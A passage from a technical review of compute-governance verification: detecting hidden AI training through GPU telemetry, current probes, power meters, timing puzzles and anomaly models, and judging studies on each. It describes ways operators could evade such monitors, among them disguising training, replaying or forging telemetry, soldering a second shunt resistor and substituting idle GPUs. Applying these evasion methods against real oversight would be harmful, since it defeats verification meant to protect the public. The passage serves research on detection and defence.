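The harder family disguises a light form of fine-tuning. This would leave a serious gap in a rule that covers fine-tuning, but it is less relevant to a rule aimed at training large new models from scratch.

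Rahman and Tajdari call this round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. They also release their own classifier and invite others to attack it. This helps research, but a regulator who used the published version unchanged would give every operator the same access as the thief.

The experiment also ended once the defender had refitted the classifier. Nobody examined the refitted version and wrote a disguise against it. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether more rounds of disguise and refitting would make the classifier resistant to disguises in general, or whether an evader with access to it can always find another weakness. Their conclusion that defenders have a structural advantage depends on the answer, at least against operators who can obtain the classifier.

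### Missed windows and false alarms

A high detection rate is of little use without a low false-positive rate, and the paper doesn't report a false-positive rate for the classifiers trained with one family left out. The classifier trained on the whole collection had a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent.

If that rate also applies here, and the 42.6 percent counts windows, watching a job for longer would make the disguise much easier to detect. Of the 240 windows in an hour, a monitor would flag about 102 for a job using the hardest disguise and about seven for an ordinary job. But the 42.6 percent is an average over three variants of the disguise. One variant might go almost unflagged for hours while another is flagged constantly, and the operator would choose the one flagged least. Ordinary work that resembles training could also produce far more than seven flags.

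### Several GPUs, but one server

The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of training in each of the four multi-GPU families when they were left out of the data it learned from. Rahman and Tajdari consider this their most relevant result because large models need many GPUs. They attribute the high detection rate to the extra communication between GPUs, which gives the evader more to hide.

This result calls for caution because the four families are multi-GPU versions of two disguises from round 3, so leaving one out still left close relatives in the training data. Before the researchers trained the classifier on any of the four, its detection rate was as low as 71 percent. Neither family from round 5 is among the multi-GPU ones, so the test also doesn't show what an evader who knows the classifier could do on several GPUs.

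As in the rest of the study, no job used more than eight GPUs in one server, and all the disguises were ordinary PyTorch programs. A well-funded operator could write its own GPU kernels to control the chip's activity more finely, but Rahman and Tajdari did not test this. Two researchers with rented servers also probably did not find every disguise that a state could develop over several years.

### What hiding costs

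Even a disguise that evades detection is of little use to an operator if it slows training almost to a halt. Rahman and Tajdari write that the overhead is "unviable at frontier scale", but they don't report how much any disguise slowed training. Their detection rates therefore don't distinguish disguises that barely slow training from those that nearly stop it.

Other studies give some idea of how much extra computing a disguise requires. The disguises that *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* tested with a current probe reduced training throughput by 28 to 69 percent, so the same training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPU-hours. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the strongest disguise against a simulated facility meter needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same model quality. That figure comes from training a model with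 only 30 million weights, and it could be different for a large one.

A doubling of costs might deter a company racing its competitors but not a state that wants a particular model and has spare chips.

Disguises can also leave traces outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug test of a desktop computer included 36 disguised runs. The components other than the GPU drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary machine learning and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under four families of disguise, because these kept the CPU busy. NVML doesn't show this difference, but a power meter on the server would. The extra CPU load could be a side effect of how the researchers wrote the disguised programs, so an operator might be able to avoid it.

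### Does energy give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari also give a theoretical reason to think the defender has an advantage. They argue from the computation involved that training takes three times as much energy per token as inference, so energy use can help identify the job. They expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to imitate the other signals.

The claim about computation is sound for ordinary training, but the ratio of training to inference operations is lower for LoRA. The GPU still passes the error signal back through the frozen weights, but it doesn't need to compute gradients for them. That removes about half of the backward pass, so LoRA training takes roughly twice as many operations as inference.

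The link between computation and energy is weaker. *SweetSpot* (2026), a model of the energy efficiency of inference, starts by observing that moving data to and from memory often takes more energy than the arithmetic. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes how reading a prompt draws high power briefly, while generating an answer draws lower power over many steps. Generation still uses a lot of energy, because each step has to fetch all the model's weights.

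The following estimates are for a model with one billion 16-bit weights on an H100 NVL. They assume that training and prompt reading run at half the chip's peak speed and draw 400 watts. They also assume that text generation draws 250 watts and that its speed is limited only by how fast the chip can fetch the weights.

| Work | Time per token (microseconds) | Energy per token (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|
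| Training | 14.4 | 5.7 |
| Reading prompts | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Generating text for 32 users at once | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Generating text for one user | 513 | 128 |

Training takes three times as much energy per token as reading prompts, as the argument predicts. But it takes only 1.4 times as much as generating text for 32 users, and less than a twentieth as much as generating text for one user. The threefold difference therefore holds only when the GPU processes tokens equally efficiently in both kinds of work.

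The last step fails because telemetry doesn't include token counts. A GPU that used one million joules could have trained this model on about 174 million tokens or processed 522 million prompt tokens, and the energy alone doesn't show which.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that even a verifier who knows exactly how much declared work ran would learn little from energy use alone. On an A100, the energy per operation in matrix multiplication varied by a factor of about 25, mostly because of the number format. With 16-bit numbers it still varied by a factor of two, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values being multiplied. A verifier who sees a high total can't tell whether the declared work used a lot of energy per operation or used little and other work ran too.

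Kimpson and colleagues expressed the uncertainty as a share of the machine's full capacity for declared work over the same period. In their experiments, hidden computing could reach 0.41 of that capacity without making the total energy use look suspicious. Their theoretical upper limit was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. Further checks and assumptions lowered the limit to 0.059, but one of the checks requires observing the chip's clock speed independently, and no method for doing that is ready to deploy.

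Rahman and Tajdari also cite a study of Microsoft's data centers as evidence that inference uses less power than training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that training clusters left about 3 percent of their power capacity unused at peak times, compared with about 21 percent for inference clusters, mainly because the GPUs in a training job reach their peaks together. Single inference servers also had high peaks, so the finding applies to whole clusters of undisguised work and is weak evidence about the energy per token on one GPU.

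The energy argument does support a limit on how much training an operator can hide. Every training step takes energy and chip time that the operator can't use for something else. If the verifier knows the total of either, it can calculate the most training that could have taken place, though this limit may be loose. A reliable token count for the declared inference would tighten the limit. Even so, a particular window of telemetry may not look like training.

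### Hidden cryptocurrency miners

Security researchers faced a similar problem with criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) used hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title), which record events inside a CPU such as failed memory lookups. They recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second while two laptops mined 11 currencies or did 11 ordinary tasks, including video calls, games and molecular simulations. A random forest distinguished mining from the other tasks with 100 percent accuracy on one laptop and 99.9 percent on the other. *SoK* (2021), a survey of cryptomining malware, describes several other detectors that use these counters.

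The classifier also recognized Bitcoin mining by programs it hadn't been trained on, with at least 99.7 percent accuracy. Programs that mine the same currency must all run the same algorithm, because the currency's network rejects results from any other. AI training has no such fixed algorithm, so programmers can rearrange the work in many more ways. Different hardware was a bigger obstacle for the classifier than unfamiliar mining programs, since a version fitted on one model of processor was useless on another.

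Gangwal and colleagues did not test any disguises. They reasoned that a miner could avoid detection by slowing down or by running other calculations alongside, but that either would reduce its income. They assumed that attackers want the highest profit. Rahman and Tajdari compare this lost income to the throughput that someone training a model loses by disguising the work.

The assumption is doubtful even for miners. A criminal who doesn't pay for the computer or the electricity still makes money at half speed, and some mining malware already pauses while the owner is using the machine. The assumption is even weaker for training. A miner loses income with every slowdown, but a state or company that trains a forbidden model gets most of the benefit when the run finishes. It may accept a much slower run as long as nobody stops it before then.

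## Whether the readings themselves can be trusted

Rahman and Tajdari's disguises changed what the GPU did, but the readings were still accurate. An operator who controls the server can more simply leave the training program unchanged and send the verifier false readings.

### From the sensor to the verifier

A power reading passes through several components before a verifier sees it.

| Link | What happens there | Who controls it |
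|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the GPU board | Measures the current | Manufacturer designs it, operator has physical access |
| GPU firmware | Averages the measurements and stores the latest value | NVIDIA, which signs the firmware |
| Driver | Fetches the value from the GPU | Operator |
| NVML | Passes the value to other programs | Operator |
| Monitoring program | Adds the time and sends the reading | Operator |
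| Network | Carries the reading out of the building | Operator, up to the edge of the site |
| Verifier's server | Runs the classifier | Verifier |

Someone with administrator rights on the server can replace the driver, the library and the monitoring program. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues add that such a person can also reset, forge or suppress the GPU's own counters. The firmware is harder to change because NVIDIA signs it, but its source code is secret, so outsiders can't easily examine it.

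Someone with physical access to a GPU can even tamper with its power sensor. The sensor measures current by the small voltage across a resistor, and hobbyists have long soldered a second resistor on top to make a card report less power than it draws. A second resistor of equal value would halve the reported power, but the timing of its rises and falls would stay the same.

### Why a better classifier wouldn't help

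An operator could record a day of telemetry while a GPU runs a chatbot, then send the verifier that recording while the GPU trains a model. A classifier uses only the readings, so its detection rate on the recording would equal its false-positive rate on that chatbot. For Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, the average false-positive rate is about 3 percent of windows. A more accurate classifier would raise fewer false alarms on chatbots, so it would flag the recording even less often.

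A verifier could catch a careless forgery if, for example, the same recording arrived twice. But the operator could avoid repeats by forwarding live readings from another GPU that really is running a chatbot. Gargiulo and Kulp also conclude in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that training a classifier on more disguises can't solve this problem.

### Three guarantees

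Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their results depend on when the operator is the suspect:

1. **A protected read path.** The monitoring program has to get its values from a source that the operator can't alter, such as a protected part of the GPU's firmware.
2. **Signed and fresh messages.** A secret key built into the hardware signs each message, which exposes any later change. To prevent replays, the verifier sends a random number that it uses only once, and the signed reply has to contain it. A recording from last week would contain last week's number.
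3. **An attested monitoring program.** In attestation, hardware computes a hash of the software on a machine and signs it, and the verifier compares the hash with the expected one. Otherwise an operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

If a program on the server signs the readings after the driver delivers them, the signature protects whatever values the driver supplied, including false ones. If the GPU itself signed each reading and the verifier ran the classifier, the operator's software would only forward messages, so there would be much less need to attest it. But the verifier would then receive all the raw readings, which some operators might object to.

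None of these protections forces an operator to send readings. The verifier would have to treat missing readings as a reason to inspect, and would need a list of all the GPUs that should be reporting.

### What current GPUs provide

Kimpson and colleagues write that protected read paths and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist. NVIDIA does sell GPUs with some of the necessary parts, and its newest monitoring service uses them.

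The service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available at no cost to customers with recent NVIDIA data-center GPUs, according to Converge Digest. NVIDIA announced it as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. A program on each server, the agent, streams telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the data includes clock speeds, memory use and memory errors, and the agent gets its recurring measurements from DCGM and related sources on the server. These readings therefore pass through software that the operator controls.

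The service also checks the GPU itself. According to NVIDIA, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with a certificate stored on the chip. An NVIDIA server compares them with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or fail. The check runs once a day or on demand. It works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, though the service can still monitor the older H100 and H200.

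A pass is evidence that the GPU has genuine firmware. It doesn't establish that the power value NVIDIA received is the one the firmware measured, because NVIDIA describes signatures on the firmware evidence but not on the telemetry. The key on the chip could perhaps sign telemetry too, but NVIDIA would have to build that function.

NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. Customers could change the code, and NVIDIA doesn't mention any check that they are running the original. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, customers can now request inventory reports with an NVIDIA signature. The signature protects a report from later changes but doesn't make the data in it more reliable.

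A monitoring program could run in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the server's administrator. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests such a machine together with an H100 or B200 GPU. This setup could supply part of the third guarantee, but Monfared and colleagues doubt that it would stop a well-funded operator. Researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of protection, in one case with a cheap attack that also affected NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA does not try to prevent advanced physical attacks, but an operator who keeps the GPUs in its own building has years to attempt them.

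### Comparing reported power with a meter

A verifier can check one of the nine NVML signals, power, with a separate meter. In a small test of this kind, Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power at the wall with a smart plug. Across 3,698 pairs of readings from 13 ordinary workloads, including an idle GPU, wall power and NVML power had a correlation of 0.895, so NVML power accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in wall power. The correlation was 0.878 with the 36 disguised runs included.

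Their fitted line for ordinary work predicts wall power as 0.97 times NVML power plus 76 watts, with a typical error of 38 watts. If a GPU draws 300 watts for training while the operator reports 150 watts, the line predicts 222 watts at the wall, but the meter would show about 367. The 145-watt difference is almost four times the typical error, so a verifier would probably notice it. If the operator understated power by only 30 watts, the difference would be within the typical error.

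A replayed recording would also peak and dip at the wrong times, even if its average were right. To pass, an operator would have to report nearly the true power from second to second and forge the other signals to match. This could hide how much memory the job uses, for example, but not how its power draw changes over time.

This use of a meter still needs testing, because none of the 49 runs included falsified NVML readings. The computer also had just one GPU. In a server with eight, a single meter measures only their combined power, so an operator could attribute one GPU's power to another. A trusted meter also limits how much hidden computing is possible, although Kimpson and colleagues found that limit loose when the verifier has only power readings.

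### Timing tests on an untrusted GPU

Monfared and colleagues use a verifier that sends the GPU a task and measures how long the answer takes, without using the GPU's counters. If another program is using the same part of the chip, the answer comes late. They designed the tests for settings in which neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted.

Three of the four tests are puzzles that each put load on a different part of the GPU:

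- In a hash puzzle, the GPU tries random inputs until the hash falls below a target. Each attempt needs a lot of memory traffic. The time varies widely because success is a matter of luck, so the verifier needs many samples.
- In a squaring puzzle, the GPU squares a large number again and again. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't shorten the chain. The times are much more regular.
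- In a matrix puzzle, the GPU multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which occupies its tensor cores. The verifier can check the product with random vectors, at about one two-thousandth of the work.

All three puzzles took longer when a language model ran on the same GPU, and larger models tended to cause longer delays. But they have to run continuously, which uses power and slows legitimate work.

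The fourth test checks whether the GPU's memory is free. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a fresh random number, and the GPU must compute a hash by reading the data in an order that depends on that number. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe connection. In 550 measurements, the delay exceeded 350 milliseconds, which made the two cases easy to tell apart. Copying the data back just in time wouldn't work well, since moving 60 GB over PCIe takes about a second.

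The test leaves 20 GB of memory for other work on an 80 GB H100. Training with Adam takes 16 bytes per weight, so at most about 1.25 billion weights would fit. An operator could get around this limit by spreading a model over many GPUs. A thousand GPUs would have 20 TB left, enough in principle for more than a trillion weights.

The memory test hardly slows a small model that fits into the remaining space, but an honest company can't use the 60 GB that the test occupies. It is therefore better suited to GPUs that should be idle than to those running a large chatbot. The test also can't distinguish training from running a finished model. A finished model with 72 billion weights caused the same kind of delay, because it needed the memory that held the verifier's data.

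Another gap in the tests is that an operator could use an idle H100 to respond in place of a busy one. Monfared and colleagues propose a check based on small rounding differences between GPU models, but it can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model, a limitation they accept. If every GPU had to hold different data, each busy H100 would need its own idle substitute, which would at least make cheating expensive. Monfared and colleagues give no false-positive or false-negative rates for any of the tests and leave the choice of thresholds to future work.

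### A current probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current that flows into a GPU, using a probe that would belong to the verifier. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire, around the power cable of an H200 NVL. A changing current in the cable produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the coil:

voltage = constant × rate of change of the current

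Electronics in the probe convert this voltage back into a current signal. The coil doesn't touch the cable's metal or require software on the server.

A constant current induces no voltage, so the probe can't distinguish a steady 300 watts from a steady 600. Its range starts at 34 cycles a second, far above the rate of most training steps. The steps still appear indirectly, because the fast fluctuations in the current grow and shrink as the GPU moves between phases of a step. Gargiulo and Kulp measure the strength of these fluctuations every 2 milliseconds and call the result the envelope.

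They recorded each of 17 language models ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training (ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation). Another 250 recordings cover 24 kinds of non-AI computing and an idle GPU, for a total of 930. Each recording lasts five seconds and has ten million readings per second.

Like Rahman and Tajdari, they use two random forests in sequence. On language models missing from the training data, the forests classified 97 percent of recordings correctly, with a macro-F1 of 0.955. Labeling every recording "training" would have been correct 55 percent of the time.

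The optimizer update is the most recognizable part of training. It spends most of its time moving data, which makes the current quieter than during the forward and backward passes. Almost all of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second, so the probe doesn't need to sample at its full rate. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, accuracy fell only to about 95 percent.

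The choice of workloads limits how far the 97 percent applies to a real data center. The inference recordings cover only the processing of prompts, at the same batch size as training. This makes inference hard to distinguish from training in one respect, because the forward passes are the same, but a chatbot also spends much of its time generating text. The non-AI workloads are mostly single operations, such as sorting or copying memory, and include no complete simulations. Every training recording also contains at least one full optimizer update, but if an operator updated the weights only once every 30 seconds, most five-second recordings would not contain one.

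### Four disguises and an added rule

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 runs of disguised training, 170 for each of four disguises. The table shows the percentage of these runs that the classifier detected, as 95 percent intervals across the 17 models.

| Disguise | Trained on ordinary work only | Also trained on the other three disguises | Trained on all four, new language model |
|---|---|---|---|
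| Optimizer update split into small pieces | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Throttled training | 74–92 | 100 | 100 |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100 | 99–100 | 100 |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74 | 48–88 | 86–100 |
| The same, with the added rule | 90–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

The disguise in the last two rows is the hardest to detect because LoRA changes few weights and its updates are short. An update takes up only about 1 percent of the five-second recording, so it barely affects features computed over the whole recording.

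The added rule looks for the update directly. It applies only when the second forest has answered "inference":

1. Compute the envelope in steps of half a millisecond, and average it over every stretch of 20 milliseconds.
2. Divide the lowest of these averages by the envelope's median and subtract the result from 1. This gives the depth of the deepest dip.
3. Change the answer to "training" if the depth exceeds a threshold and most of the signal's power during the dip lies below 10,000 cycles a second. The second condition excludes dips that occur because the GPU is idle.

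For example, if the envelope has a median of 2.0 amps and falls to 0.64 amps, the depth is 1 − 0.64 / 2.0 = 0.68, a typical value for this disguise. The threshold was 0.32 for the classifier trained on the other three disguises, so the rule would change the answer to "training".

Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this particular disguise, which makes its detection rate of at least 98 percent less impressive. They set the threshold so that the rule would cause no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold using only some of those recordings and tested the rule on the rest, the rule added 2.5 percentage points to this classifier's false-alarm rate. They also didn't test a disguise designed to evade the rule, such as splitting the short LoRA update into pieces too small to cause a deep dip.

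Gargiulo and Kulp compare their 48 to 88 percent with the 42.6 percent that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected on its hardest disguise, and suggest that the faster probe makes such disguises much harder to achieve. That may be true, but the two experiments used different programs, GPUs and window lengths, and Rahman and Tajdari's evader could study an earlier version of the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite 98.2 percent as that classifier's average on unfamiliar disguises, but the correct figure is 92.2 percent.

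### What a probe costs

A verifier would need physical access to every GPU it measures, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would probably also need staff on site all the time. The probe also needs protection, because an operator might move the cable out of the probe's loop, supply the GPU through a second cable or smooth the current before it reaches the probe. Seals and inspections could make such tampering harder, but no published test has measured how well they would work for GPU probes.

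The H200 NVL is a plug-in card with its own power cable, which a probe can clamp. Large training servers usually contain GPU modules mounted on a shared board. These modules would be difficult to fit with a probe because they have no such cable.

The probe also replaces nine signals with one, so it can't measure how much memory a job uses or how much data crosses the PCIe connection. A verifier could use the probe alongside NVML and check the power NVML reports against the measured current, but Gargiulo and Kulp don't test this.

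The loss of privacy may be the probe's hardest drawback to accept. At two bytes per reading, the probe produces 20 MB of data per second for each GPU, which can reveal more than the type of work. Other researchers have recovered the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A state that accepts telemetry because it reveals little might refuse a foreign probe that could expose its models. A slower probe would reveal less, and the small loss of accuracy at lower sampling rates suggests that it could still identify the type of work.

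*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* argues that verifiers will rarely get access to individual GPUs and will more likely have a meter on a rack or on the supply to the whole building. Such a meter might take ten readings a second. In large training runs, all GPUs compute and then exchange results about once a second, so their combined power rises and falls with each cycle. The paper's detector can follow these cycles even when they change speed. In simulations where the training was not disguised, it recognized at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

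The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with one false alarm per thousand honest runs. It detects a regular rhythm, so other jobs with a similar cycle would also trigger it. The detector has not been tested on power data from a real data center.

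## Work the classifier has never seen

A monitored GPU will eventually run a program unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Unless "none of these" is one of its possible answers, the classifier will assign that program to one of the classes it was trained on.

A closed-set classifier assigns every case to one of its known classes, while an open-set classifier can also label a case "unknown" if it belongs to none of them. *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024) splits the open-set task into deciding whether a job belongs to any known class and, if it does, deciding which one.

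### A weather simulation among 26 networks

The classifiers that Tang and colleagues trained on the MIT data are closed-set, so they would label a weather simulation as one of the 26 neural networks they were trained to recognize. In a random forest, the trees' votes always add up to 100 percent, so some network gets the most votes whatever the job is.

The table shows made-up votes from a forest of 100 trees. The last column shows "unknown" unless at least 75 trees agree, the rule Ates and colleagues used on Volta.

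| Job | Votes | Closed-set answer | Answer with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training BERT | BERT 91, others 9 | BERT | BERT |
| Training ResNet50 | ResNet50 52, ResNet50_v1.5 45, others 3 | ResNet50 | Unknown |
| Weather simulation, uneven load | Inception4 38, U5-128 33, others 29 | Inception4 | Unknown |
| Weather simulation, steady load | Inception4 88, others 12 | Inception4 | Inception4 |

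The threshold catches the uneven simulation because the trees disagree about it, but it misses the steady one. If nearly all the training examples above 220 watts came from Inception4 jobs, many trees will assign everything above that level to Inception4, including a simulation that draws 240 watts. The trees agree because they learned the same rule, so their agreement doesn't measure how closely the simulation resembles a real Inception4 job.

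The threshold also rejects the real ResNet50 job, whose votes are split between two versions of one network. No threshold would get all four jobs right, because it would have to accept a job with 52 votes and reject one with 88.

Cluster operators can often tolerate a classifier that must match every job to a known one. When *Minos* matches a new program to the most similar known program, a bad match wastes some power or slows the program somewhat. A verifier learns little even from a correct "unknown", because a neural network designed after the training data was collected would get the same label as an unfamiliar weather simulation.

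A classifier that only distinguishes training from everything else has the same problem. Rahman and Tajdari's examples of "not training" came from 40 inference workloads and 16 others, and they list data processing and predictive analytics among the kinds of work they left out. The classifier would still label such a job "training" or "not training", but its examples give no assurance that the label would be right.

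### Sorting a year of jobs on Summit

The largest test of open-set classification on job records used data from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) had analyzed more than 100 readings per second from each Summit node throughout 2020. Karimi and colleagues used the power readings from 2021, which cover whole nodes and so include the CPUs as well as the GPUs.

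Nobody had labeled the jobs, so the team created classes from the data:

1. Average each node's power over every 10 seconds, then average over all the nodes of a job. This gives one series per job, whatever its size.
2. Cut the series into four equal parts and compute 186 features. Most of them count how often power rises or falls by a certain amount, such as 100 to 200 watts, in one part of the job. Divide the counts by the job's length.
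3. Compress the 186 features to 10 numbers with a neural network. A second network tries to rebuild the original features from the 10 numbers, which forces the first to keep the important information.
4. Group jobs whose 10 numbers lie close together. Jobs in sparsely filled regions stay outside every group.

The team ran about 200,000 jobs through this procedure. It dropped groups with fewer than 50 jobs and groups whose power curves looked too mixed. The remaining 119 groups, with about 60,000 jobs in total, became the classes.

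The classes on Summit therefore describe shapes of power curve, and different programs can produce the same shape. Most machine-learning jobs had high-power, compute-intensive curves, but so did most aerodynamics jobs. A verifier would not be able to reliably identify neural network training from the broad type of curve.

Karimi and colleagues' classifier uses a neural network that places each job at a point in space. Each class has a center, the average position of its training examples. The classifier assigns a new job to the class with the nearest center, or labels it "unknown" if that center is farther away than a threshold. This should handle the steady weather simulation better than a vote, because a job can be nearer to Inception4 than to any other class and still be too far away to be labeled Inception4.

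Distances are useful for this only if the jobs of a class lie close to their center. During training, the network therefore minimizes a sum of two terms:

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(d_own − d_other)) + λ × d_own

Here d_own is the distance from a job to the center of its own class, the sum runs over the distances to all other centers, and λ sets the weight of the second term. For a job at distance 1 from its own center and distances 4 and 5 from two others, the first term is ln(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or 0.066. A job at distances 11, 14 and 15 gets the same value because the first term depends only on the differences between distances. The second term is 11 times as large for the second job and pulls that job toward its center.

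### Scores on Summit's later jobs

With a random 80/20 split, the closed-set version correctly classified 93 percent of test jobs among 17 classes and 86 percent among all 119. To test the open-set version, the team left some of the 119 classes out of training and treated them as unknown. This version was between 87 and 93 percent accurate.

In a second test, the classifiers were trained on jobs from the first months of a period and evaluated on later ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

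| Months of training data | Known classes | Naming known jobs, next month | Naming known jobs, next three months | Open-set test, next month | Open-set test, next three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 71 | 66 | 91 | 90 |
| 3 | 80 | 81 | 66 | 86 | 85 |
| 6 | 96 | 82 | 64 | 89 | 89 |
| 9 | 96 | 92 | 49 | 84 | 82 |
| 11 | 118 | 58 | – | 85 | – |

The classifier was much less accurate at naming later jobs, even though they all belonged to classes it had learned. The lowest accuracy, 49 percent, comes from a single test period, because a year has room for only one nine-month training period followed by a three-month test. The 58 percent likewise comes from December alone. Still, accuracy over the three months after training never exceeded 66 percent. Users often submit the same program many times within a few weeks, so a random split probably put near-copies in both the training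 and test sets and made the first test too easy.

The open-set scores held up better, but they are harder to interpret. Karimi and colleagues describe them as accuracy on jobs from unknown classes, but a classifier could score 100 percent on that measure by rejecting every job. They don't report how many known jobs the classifier wrongly rejected. Their plot of accuracy against the distance threshold must include known jobs, because accuracy is poor when the threshold is very small and the classifier rejects almost everything. Accuracy in that plot therefore depends on the mix of known and unknown jobs in the test.

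The unknown jobs also came from the 119 groups, whose members resemble each other. The test left out the roughly 140,000 jobs that the team had set aside, which made up 70 percent of the total and which a working monitor would have to handle every day. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, reports an accuracy of over 85 percent for identifying unknown jobs.

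Summit's staff can let unknown jobs accumulate. Every three or four months, the system groups them again, and a person decides whether a new group should become a class. This works for an operator who wants an overview of energy use. A verifier would have to investigate unknown jobs much sooner, and would need to find out what the jobs in a new class compute before accepting it. Otherwise, an operator could run hidden training often enough for it to become a known class.

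### Why most alarms can be false

Even on familiar work, most of a classifier's flags can be false if training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a detection rate of 98.90 percent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. Suppose it monitors 10,000 windows, 100 of which show training. It would flag about 99 of the training windows and about 303 of the others, so only about one in four flags would be correct.

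In general, if p is the share of windows with training, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

| Share of windows with training | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

More than half of the windows in Rahman and Tajdari's recordings show training, which is why their reported precision is as high as 97.39 percent. If only 1 percent of windows showed training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11 percent, less than a twenty-fifth of the reported rate, for nine out of ten flags to be correct.

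A verifier would act on jobs rather than windows, though, and the error rate for jobs depends on how the window errors are spread as well as how frequent they are. Across many one-hour inference jobs with 240 windows each, a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent could mean that the errors fall on random windows. It could also mean that the classifier gets every window wrong in 3.06 percent of the jobs and none wrong in the rest, for instance because those jobs run a program that it always mistakes for training.

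| Rule for suspecting a job | Honest jobs under suspicion, errors on random windows | Honest jobs under suspicion, errors concentrated in a few jobs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flagged window | 99.9% | 3.06% |
| More than half of all windows flagged | Almost 0% | 3.06% |

If errors are random, requiring more than half of a job's windows to be flagged removes nearly all false alarms. No such rule helps if the errors are concentrated in certain jobs, and with 1 percent of jobs training, still only about one suspected job in four would really be training. Likewise, the 1.1 percent of training windows that the classifier misses could be scattered over many runs, all of which a longer observation would identify, or they could come from one kind of training that it never recognizes.

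The errors are probably concentrated in certain programs, because windows of telemetry from the same program resemble each other. A verifier planning inspections would therefore need error rates for each workload and for whole jobs, measured on a realistic mix of work.

### Is this the declared work?

A verifier can check whether a GPU runs only the work its operator has declared, rather than trying to detect training. Scher and Thiergart proposed such a check in 2024, and Kimpson tested it in November 2026 on one H200, using 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from 62 runs.

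The declared work consisted of generating text, processing prompts and sitting idle. For each five-second window, Kimpson computed 25 features that do not depend on the absolute size of the current. He then fitted an isolation forest, a kind of one-class model, which learns from examples of a single category.

An isolation forest contains many trees, here 500, that separate the examples with random cuts. Each cut is made on one feature, at a random value between its lowest and highest. Suppose a feature has the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.0. The first cut has a 96 percent chance of falling between 1.3 and 9.0, which separates 9.0 from the rest, while separating 1.1 from its neighbors takes several more cuts. An unusual window therefore tends to be separated after few cuts, which gives it a high score.

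Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of windows in separate recordings of declared work scored above it. A new window began every second, and the monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows, including those with disguised training. In one disguise, training ran as a second process beside the declared inference and used the leftover capacity. On a separate test day, training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes alternated with text generation. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

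The rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work is less informative than it seems, because the GPU was idle for about 95 percent of that time. It generated text for only 28 minutes, with no false alarms. Kimpson calculates that such a short test is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 false alarms per hour. Even one per 8.8 hours would mean about 2,700 a day on 1,000 GPUs.

The margin between declared and hidden work was also small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training windows scored between 0.66 and 0.71, whether or not the training was hidden. Undeclared non-AI computing scored in the same range as training. The model also flagged every window of a run that computed weight updates and then discarded them, so it trained nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an inquiry but isn't yet evidence of a violation.

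### When the reference recording is wrong

The check depends on reference recordings of declared work. One part of these recordings is used to fit the model, and another to set the threshold. Kimpson left some declared work out of one or both parts and reran the monitor.

| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training on the test day | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
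| Text generation, prompts, idle | Text generation, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation | Text generation | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation | Text generation, idle | All 188 episodes missed | None |

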